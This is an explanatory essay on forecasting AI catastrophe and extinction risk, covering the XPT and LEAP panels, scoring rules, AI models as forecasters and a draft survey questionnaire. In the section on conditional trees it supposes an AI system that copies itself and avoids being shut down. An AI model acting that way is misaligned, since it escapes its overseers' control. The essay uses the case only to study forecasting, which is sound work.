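Surveys can show what a group believes, but not whether it is right. Researchers in other fields find out whose forecasts to trust by collecting predictions and later comparing them with events. The XPT applied this method to threats to humanity's survival. In a first comparison, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over a few years, which doesn't help much in choosing between their estimates of extinction risk.

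### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the first of its four stages, everyone made forecasts alone. In the second, they discussed their forecasts in teams drawn only from their own group. In the third, the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute offered participants money for persuading others as well as for accuracy, so people with good evidence had a reason to share it.

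After four months, the groups' medians were still far apart.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones. Those who saw a high risk from AI also tended to see one from biological threats and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

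Several participants blamed the format in comments under the institute's announcement. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten most of the arguments by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

A better format might not have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

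### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute included short-run questions in the XPT to check who was forecasting well. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

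Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
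| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts look like the better guides to AI in this table, but its four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same advances in language models probably lie behind them all. The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. If the experts generally expect rapid change, that would explain their performance on both topics.

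Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

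The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserved more weight, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. The institute could have missed a modest link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and that noise pulls correlations towards zero. A commenter on the 2023 announcement points out that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter concedes that the sample is tiny and that ties between these forecasters may explain the pattern.

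### A milestone 24 years early

Events have also overtaken some of the forecasts in ESPAI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2050, later than for any of the other 38 tasks in the survey.

AI took less than three years. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof by one of its internal systems that the equations describing fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous Millennium problem, which he had found with the AI model Claude. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the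 proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

In the ESPAI forecast, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so AI may have reached the milestone before September.

A 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result cannot prove the forecast wrong, and it would be unfair to judge a survey of 39 tasks by its largest miss. However, the researchers also thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, and the Navier–Stokes proof alone would qualify. Three years later, professional forecasters were still expecting slower progress than occurred. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*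 that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. According to Williams, after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of December.

LEAP's forecasters could still score well with a wrong forecast. In 2025, both experts and superforecasters on the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2030 at about 20%. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert put the chance by 2040 at 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published, and it took seven years to recognize the first one. A similar wait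 would delay the verdict on Navier–Stokes until 2033. Anyone who gave a low probability for 2030 would then score well, even though AI had solved two of the problems by 2026.

### What an error about progress means for risk

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. Misjudging the speed of progress mainly affects someone's estimate of how likely very powerful AI is to arrive by 2100, not their estimate of how likely it is to kill everyone if it does.

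Suppose a superforecaster thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving, with a 0.475% chance of extinction if it does. Multiplying these gives 0.38%, the XPT median. If the superforecaster became certain that powerful AI would arrive, the forecast would rise only to 0.475%. For the same change to raise a 0.38% forecast to the experts' 3%, the initial chance of arrival would have to be below 13%. LEAP's superforecasters put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so most of the gap between the groups probably comes from different views of how dangerous such AI would be.

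Faster progress could make AI more dangerous, as LEAP's experts thought. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI also have reason to be less sure of their other views about it, but being less sure need not make them more worried. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% and loses confidence in their understanding of AI should probably lower that estimate.

The Riemann proof supports different conclusions about danger. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, who called the problem an "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the possibility that mathematical skill doesn't carry over to much else, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

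### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule, the logarithmic score, takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an event at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in a million, and the event doesn't happen. Their scores are

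ln(0.999) ≈ −0.001 and ln(0.999999) ≈ −0.000001.

If one forecaster gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance and a second gives it a 1 in a million chance, their probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand. Yet under logarithmic scoring, the second forecaster scores only about 0.001 higher if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, the first forecaster scores much higher, at −6.9 against −13.8, but when the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate those scores.

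Researchers can combine forecasts of rare events that leave survivors, but they need a great many forecasts. Even if each event's true probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of a thousand independent events will happen. A forecaster who said 1 in a million would then score one point better than one who correctly said 1 in 1,000.

Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement in the XPT either. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% will score only 0.027 points better than the experts' 3% on a logarithmic scoring rule. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should then put the probability at 50.7% for the superforecasters' estimate and 49.3% for the experts'.

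### Substitutes for an answer

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasters against one another. The organisers put skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If people expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, they do best by estimating the true probability themselves. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question even if nobody will ever learn the answer.

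The incentive fails when someone thinks the others are wrong. If Ruth believes the risk of extinction is 8% but expects the other group to say 1%, she earns more by writing 1%. The incentive also doesn't penalize an error that everyone shares. In the XPT, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from every source. That is evidence for the lower estimates only if people who predict other forecasters well also predict events decades away well, which the Forecasting Research Institute has not yet established.

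Researchers can also look for near-term indicators, events in the next few years that would show whether worried or unworried people have the more accurate view of AI. Researchers found few in the XPT, because the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, and events that both groups expect can't show which group is right.

Even a serious accident might not show which group's forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Such an event would therefore not count against the superforecasters, even though superforecasters in the XPT were much less worried than experts about extinction.

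Conditional trees are used to find better indicators. Researchers ask people which future events would most change their minds. For each event, people estimate the chance that it happens, and the chance of extinction if it does and if it doesn't. Later events can branch off from earlier ones. Suppose Ruth and Omar, an invented sceptic, consider whether independent testers will find, by 2030, an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

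| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find such a system | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction if they do | 12% | 8% |
| Chance of extinction if they don't | 2% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of extinction | 8% | 0.5% |

Ruth and Omar start 7.5 points apart. The gap shrinks to 4 points if the testers find such a system and to 1.9 if they don't. It shrinks either way because Ruth and Omar disagree about what the testers will find. If they both gave the discovery the same probability, they should expect the gap to remain 7.5 points on average.

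Real disagreements have been harder to reduce. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups were about 20 points apart, and participants expected one of the best short-run questions they found to close only about one point of that gap. The last step of a tree also remains untested. By 2030, Ruth and Omar will know which of them was right about the AI system, but not whether 12% or 8% was the better estimate of what follows.

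### A share of votes is not a probability

Questions that ask people to predict one another's answers are also easy to misreport. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched actual progress. On average, the experts forecast that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

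In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as did *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the panel.

Critics on the forum first objected that the report had left out the words "best matching". The rapid scenario could be the closest of the three without coming true, and the institute agreed to add the qualification. The critics then objected, more seriously, that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win the election.

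They illustrated this with a panellist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the panellist thinks there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will say so. If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

(23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 36%.

This is 13 points higher than the panellist's own probability of rapid progress. LEAP's question was different again, because it asked for a share of the panel. Suppose the panellist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the institute penalises the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. If it penalises the absolute size of the error, the best answer is 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

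The institute used squared error, but probably few panellists did this calculation during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. So the published figure doesn't show what the panel believed. A panellist who made the same assumptions about the votes and answered 23% would see only about a 4% chance of rapid progress.

By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its announcement.

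But it defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute will be able to count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, and argued that asking Bob what his colleagues will say is more useful than asking for his own verdict. Karger also saw no large effect on the report's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence supported each one and the disputed question was one of 18.

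These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify treating the answers as beliefs about AI. Two people could both expect half the panel to choose "rapid", one because they are unsure how fast AI will progress and the other because they think the panel will choose at random. The critics suggested asking panellists for their own probability as well as a forecast the institute could score.

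The answers to LEAP's 2026 question about AGI are at least probabilities, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that a majority of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The answers still depend partly on how well the panel will judge whether AGI exists.

### Careful analysis and guesswork

Some researchers object that survey respondents give numbers without any real analysis. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he did not think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and called for research to assess each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about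 extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Both criticisms are largely accurate. Respondents took about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey and did not have to support their predictions. Grace and colleagues themselves warn readers not to treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. They defend asking because governments and companies already have to make decisions about AI and have no established method for predicting how it will develop. Researchers' estimates may be weak evidence, but a government that ignores extinction risk is also relying on a guess, usually that the risk is small or that nothing can be done about it.

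This is a good argument for using the estimates alongside other evidence, but the research that Dietterich wants is still needed. The XPT suggests that such research may not produce agreement. Its participants could spend months reading and arguing, yet their medians for extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. Careful analysis can show which assumptions an estimate depends on, and experiments can replace some of those assumptions with measurements. But any estimate of extinction risk will probably include some numbers that nobody can measure yet, such as the chance that people would regain control of a very capable AI system after losing it.

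### Forecasts by AI models

AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, started in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute repeats this every week, which would be too much work for a human panel.

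The models' median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the figure from LEAP's experts a few months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reported individual forecasts from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model can change the answer fivefold. The four forecasts are also not fully independent, because the models come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text. The models may also have drawn on human forecasts. Their median of 12.3% for a catastrophe by 2100 is almost the same as the XPT experts' 12%, which could be a coincidence or a sign that the experts' figure influenced the models' forecasts.

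The Forecasting Research Institute takes these forecasts seriously partly because AI systems do well on ordinary questions. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The questions cover subjects such as economic data, armed conflict and events on prediction markets. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed measure of human ability. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it certifies superforecasters, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

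A more recent contest between people and AI had a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals did better than every individual bot.

Market questions are a weaker test of skill because forecasters see the market's price and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price by more than chance could explain. The 527 included the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median.

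AI systems therefore seem to be at or near the level of the best humans on questions that resolve soon, but some of AIRO's forecasts are conditional on how fast AI progresses. Around November 2025, the institute found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. When Alexander wrote in November 2026, it was testing whether the models could predict the effect of changing one thing in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position. Alexander also points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and AIRO's forecasts depend heavily on that progress.

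Forecasters who are equally skilled on ordinary questions can still give very different estimates of catastrophe. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, about an eighth of AIRO's 6%. Four years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but equal accuracy on questions about exchange rates and elections gives no reason to prefer either number.

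## What would a well-specified question need?

If a pollster asks, "Are you optimistic about AI risk?" and someone says yes, the pollster cannot tell which kind of optimism that person means, or whether they were thinking about disasters or jobs. A better question specifies the kind of optimism and the risk, so that analysts don't have to guess.

### A checklist

| Part of the question | What goes wrong without it | How much it can matter |
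|---|---|---|
| Which meaning of "optimistic" | Feelings pass for forecasts | 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned, but 42% thought AI good for society |
| An outcome with a threshold | People picture different disasters | XPT experts gave 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction |
| What counts as caused by AI | People forget some routes to disaster | ESPAI's median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control |
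| An end date | Readers compare a decade with a century | XPT superforecasters gave 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100 |
| Assumptions about progress and regulation | People describe different futures | LEAP experts gave 2% for a catastrophe by 2100 with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress |
| A format for very small and very large numbers | People round to a whole percentage | The same people gave medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million |
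| A "no view" option | People make up an answer | A third of people in Cincinnati judged an Act that did not exist |
| A question on confidence | A guess looks like a considered estimate | Only 17% of the Harvard audience were very or completely confident before the talk |

A threshold should describe something that people can picture. The XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors means the death of 99.99994% of the population. Commenting on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo wrote that many forecasters were probably thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive. Grilo suggested asking about several levels in between, which a forecasting panel could do. A public survey can simply use the phrase "every human being".

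The question also needs to specify the cause carefully. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. A respondent who takes "caused by AI" to mean only harm by AI agents would leave out the danger that most Americans fear more. But listing many dangers can raise people's estimates of the overall risk, as spelling out the natural causes of death did for estimates of death from natural causes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting an ESPAI question to AI models, with a prompt that describes armies racing to build autonomous weapons, careless companies and stolen AI systems. For human respondents, one sentence that covers both deliberate and unintended harm is probably safer than such a list.

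Most surveys should ask for an overall probability and tell people to account for what they expect companies and governments to do. A sponsor who wants to know whether people think regulation would help needs at least two more questions, one assuming strict rules and one assuming none. Morris recommends such conditional questions for forecasters because policymakers can then use the probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis.

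No answer format is clearly best. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* favours frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Respondents filling in "1 in X" could likewise type a larger number to express more worry. Another commenter on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent, proposed asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for an exact figure. This makes tiny probabilities easy to give, but the ranges could suggest what a normal answer is.

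Many people will choose a "no view" option. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of the public choose "not sure" on some AI questions. Pollsters sometimes dislike losing so many answers, but without the option they would report some of these people as having opinions they don't hold.

Respondents can express confidence as a rating or a range. Kestin and Soares used a five-step rating, from a pure guess to a firm view that nothing could change. The study of AI models used a range, with lower and upper bounds meant to contain the probability with 90% confidence. Ranges carry more information, and *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) reports that people used them well to describe how much the lifespans of different animals vary. But the method could not separate doubt about a single value from real variation. A researcher who puts the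 probability of extinction at "1% to 30%" may be unsure, or may think it depends on which laws governments pass. A rating is easier for the public, and experts could give both.

### A model questionnaire

The following draft includes every part of the checklist and takes five screens.

> These questions are about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can do things people normally have to think about, such as writing or planning. Nobody knows the right answers to the questions about the future. If you have no view, please say so.
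>
> 1. How does the growing use of AI in daily life make you feel?
> *More excited than concerned / More concerned than excited / Both equally / Neither excited nor concerned / No view*
>
> 2. Over the next 20 years, will AI do more good than harm to people in this country, more harm than good, or about as much of each?
> *More good / More harm / About as much of each / No view*
>
> 3. Think of a disaster that kills at least one in ten of the world's people within five years. Count it as caused by AI if it would not have happened without AI, whether or not anyone intended it. Allow for whatever you expect companies and governments to do. What is the chance that AI causes such a disaster
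> (a) by the end of 2050? \_\_\_%
> (b) by the end of 2100, including the years before 2050? \_\_\_%
> *Any number from 0 to 100, including decimals such as 0.01 or 99.99 / No view*
>
> 4. What is the chance that AI causes the death of every human being by the end of 2100? Count the same causes, and again allow for what companies and governments will do. \_\_\_%
> *Any number from 0 to 100, including decimals such as 0.01 or 99.99 / No view*
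>
> 5. How sure are you of your answer to question 4?
> *Not at all, it was a guess / Slightly / Fairly / Very / Completely*

The survey software should swap the first two options in questions 1 and 2 for a random half of respondents, since people may favour whichever comes first. Pew Research Center does this with its own question on excitement and concern, and always keeps the middle answer last. Question 1 splits that middle answer in two to separate mixed feelings from indifference.

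Questions 1 and 2 come first because thinking about extinction could affect answers about daily life. Question 2 doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a pollster with room for one more question could ask how much good or harm people expect. Roser points out that 17% of Americans in the Ipsos survey called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good".

Question 3 uses the same dates as the XPT and LEAP. A pollster who plans to repeat the survey for decades might prefer a moving end date, such as "within the next 25 years". If someone gives a lower probability for 2100 than for 2050, the survey should display a message noting this and let them change either answer. It should do the same if they rate extinction by 2100 as more likely than a catastrophe, although they could be right, since humanity might die out too slowly to count as a catastrophe under the five-year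 limit.

The draft leaves out permanent loss of control over the future. Measuring that would require a separate question, because including it in question 4 would bring back the ambiguity in ESPAI.

Here are five invented people who would all say yes to "Are you optimistic about AI risk?"

| Why they say yes | Feeling | Good or harm | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
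|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will never be powerful enough to be dangerous | Neither | As much of each | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0% |
| The danger is real, but a good future is much likelier (Ruth) | More concerned | More good | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| AI without rules would kill everyone, but governments will step in | More concerned | More good | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Nothing terrible will happen for decades | More excited | More good | 0.1% | 40% | 30% |
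| Things usually turn out well | More excited | More good | No view | No view | No view |

Their estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0% to 30%, and one person gives no estimate. (Ruth's row is based on the assumption that she expects all of the danger before 2100.) The good-or-harm question alone would hardly distinguish between them either, because four of the five expect more good than harm.

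### Testing the draft

Researchers should test the questions in think-aloud interviews before running the survey. In these interviews, a volunteer fills in the questionnaire while saying what they think each question means and how they reach their answer. AI Impacts tested and revised its ESPAI questions this way.

*Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) describes answering a question as four steps, and the interviewer can listen for problems at each one. The volunteer has to understand the question, and may overlook "by the end of 2100". They then search their memory, and may recall only a film. Next they form a judgement, perhaps assuming that no government will act. Finally they turn that judgement into an answer, and may type 1 while saying "basically zero". The interviewer can also ask them to describe one disaster that would count and one that wouldn't.

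Ten interviews are enough to reveal common problems. If one person in five misreads a question, the chance that at least one of ten volunteers will misread it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The chance is only 40% for a mistake that one person in twenty makes, so a second round of ten after revisions is worthwhile. Volunteers who have to explain themselves probably read more carefully than people alone at a screen, so some careless misreadings won't show up in the interviews.

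Researchers need a split ballot to measure how much the answer format changes the results, because interviews cannot show this. The design here is like the nine-group experiment on percentages and odds, but with only four versions of questions 3 and 4.

| | No examples | Examples of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Version A | Version B |
| "1 in X" | Version C | Version D |

Versions B and D would list the same events, from a coin toss to death by lightning. Versions C and D would need an extra option, "more likely than not", followed by a percentage box, for people whose estimate is above 50%.

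The simplest comparison is the share of people in each version who put extinction above some level. A cut-off of 0.3% would work well because few people would give exactly that answer in either format. To find the number of people needed, the researchers must decide how small a difference they want to detect, how often they are willing to miss it, and how often they are willing to see a difference that isn't there. If the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number per version is about

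(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of experiments in which the versions make no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For shares of 50% and 60%, the formula becomes

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

Four versions would therefore take about 1,540 people. Smaller effects require many more. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 people per version, while detecting one between 50% and 70% takes about 90.

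These numbers are for comparing two single versions, such as A and C. To find the average effect of the format, researchers can compare A and B combined with C and D combined, which takes only about 193 people per version. Testing whether the examples matter more in one format than in the other takes far more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a 10-point gap between those differences takes about 785 people per version, or 3,140 in all. A team that can recruit only 1,540 people should decide in advance to focus on the simpler comparisons.

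If a fifth of people choose "no view", each version will need about 480 people to get 385 usable answers. The team should also compare the share who choose "no view" across versions. If the "1 in X" version leads people who are bad at arithmetic to choose "no view", the remaining respondents won't be comparable with the percentage group.

Weighting can also make a survey less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 people had a published margin of error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of that size. A simple random sample of about 880 people would have given the same 3.3-point margin. This loss of precision matters more for estimating public opinion than for testing the format, since random assignment makes the groups comparable without weighting.

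### What to publish

*Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists what the association's members must publish with their poll results. They must give the exact question wording and answer options, along with any earlier question or instruction that might have influenced the answers. They must also name the sponsor, describe the population and sampling frame, say whether the sample was random or opt-in, and give the field dates, number of interviews and weighting method.

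Under the 2026 list, pollsters must also disclose whether they used AI to interview people, sort written answers or generate responses, and how humans checked its work. If a sample mixes people with simulated respondents, they must state this in its description. This is particularly important for surveys about AI risk, where a reader might otherwise mistake a language model's estimate for one from a member of the public.

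AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* gives pollsters 30 days after a request to supply other details, including the unweighted size of any subgroup they reported and the records needed to calculate a response rate. AAPOR also expects members to share anonymised data on request, though they may withhold it for up to a year.

For a survey on AI risk, the response rate should be in the report from the start, because so much depends on who replied. On a standing panel it has three parts, as NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) explains. Suppose 20% of the households invited join the panel, 70% of those are still members when the survey begins, and 60% of those complete it. A report could advertise a 60% completion rate, but the response rate is

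20% × 70% × 60% = 8.4%.

NORC argues that its own panel does better than its rivals', so it has a stake in this, but the same arithmetic applies to every panel.

The report should also show the whole distribution of answers, not just the median. Bands of ten percentage points would hide most of the disagreement about extinction, so bands that grow tenfold, such as 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%, work better at the low end. Zeros and "no view" answers need their own rows, and the report should show the results from each version separately before averaging them.

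Finally, the headline number should appear with its outcome and date. "The median adult sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100" is much harder to misquote than "public puts AI risk at 5%".

### Objections

Longer questions tire people. Almost everyone who started ESPAI finished it, but they were researchers and AI Impacts paid them. The public may be less patient, and tired respondents can finish a survey by giving quick, careless answers. A pollster with little space should cut whole questions before cutting definitions, because vague answers are less useful, even if there are more of them.

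People may also skip the definitions. The LEAP question that a superforecaster misread ran to three and a half pages. In the draft above, the definition of a disaster is part of the question itself, where people are more likely to see it. Researchers could check whether respondents took it in by asking a random half of them afterwards if a particular event would count, such as an AI-designed virus that kills two billion people. They shouldn't simply discard everyone who gets this wrong, because the people who remain may be better educated or more interested in AI than the public.

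Results from a new wording can't be compared directly with results from an old one. Anyone who wants to extend Pew's series on excitement and concern would need to copy Pew's question exactly, with its three answers, and do without question 1. Alternatively, pollsters could ask a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. With 1,000 people in each half, the estimated effect of the new wording would have a margin of error of more than four percentage points, so a single round would give only a rough conversion between the two.

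The most serious objection is that asking people for a number may create an opinion where they had none. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) studied people who answered the same political questions several times. Individuals' answers changed a great deal, but the totals hardly changed. Converse concluded that many people had no real attitude and were choosing more or less at random.

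A simple calculation shows how common this could be for AI. If a share *g* of people answer at random each time, everyone else repeats their answer, and both groups have the same average and spread, then the correlation between the two sets of answers is 1 − *g*. Annenberg's correlation of 0.64 between spring and summer would mean that 36% were guessing. The real share is probably lower, since some people will have changed their minds or moved by just one step on the scale.

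Andersen and colleagues tested how much a "don't know" option reduces made-up opinions. In August 2019 they asked 1,288 people in Germany for their opinion of various organisations, six of which did not exist. A random half saw a "don't know" option, while the others could only skip the question. On average, about 30% of those who saw the option gave an opinion of an invented organisation, compared with about two thirds of those who did not.

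The name also mattered. Even when "don't know" was an option, 63% judged an "Environmental Court", but only 7% judged a "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation". People seem to have relied on clues in the name. Since "artificial intelligence" and "extinction" also provide plenty of clues, many people who have never thought about the subject will probably still answer. Their answers may reflect something real, such as a general distrust of technology, but not a considered estimate. Andersen and colleagues also found that faster answers were somewhat more likely to be invented.

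Pollsters cannot solve this by asking only people who say they are interested in AI. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on policies that did not exist. The link was stronger when the question about interest came first, perhaps because people who had just claimed an interest felt they ought to have a view. Questions about interest in AI should therefore come last. Best and McDermott warn that the problem also arises with real subjects in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, a study of American opinion on the USA Patriot Act.

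The "no view" option and the confidence rating reduce the problem, and a second interview can measure how much of it remains. A few hundred respondents could answer question 4 again a month later. If those who called their first answer a guess give almost unrelated numbers the second time, researchers should report this and show the results with and without them. If even the confident respondents' answers change a lot, the survey has measured very little.

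### Matching the design to the purpose

A newspaper poll needs questions 1 and 2, put to a probability sample of at least 1,000 adults. Yam says that Pew sticks to broad attitudes when surveying the public and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". If the newspaper also wants to report on extinction, it should use question 4 in full, including the "no view" option, rather than a question about concern, which a headline writer may report as a belief. It doesn't need four versions, but it should choose a tested one and keep using it.

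An expert survey can use the whole questionnaire, including ranges as well as ratings for confidence, and conditional questions on regulation. It should also permanently keep several versions of its questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers on every forecast in the first ESPAI, and also in its pilot studies. Dropping one version would have hidden the problem without solving it. AI Impacts now gives each person only one of these two formats throughout the survey, to avoid confusing respondents. Most of the effort should go into choosing whom to invite and getting replies, because good question wording cannot correct for a sample of enthusiasts.

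A forecasting panel needs questions that someone can score. For questions that will be settled within a few years, the organisers can write resolution criteria and pay for accuracy. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A penny for your thoughts*, review ways to reward accuracy, including the quadratic scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error.

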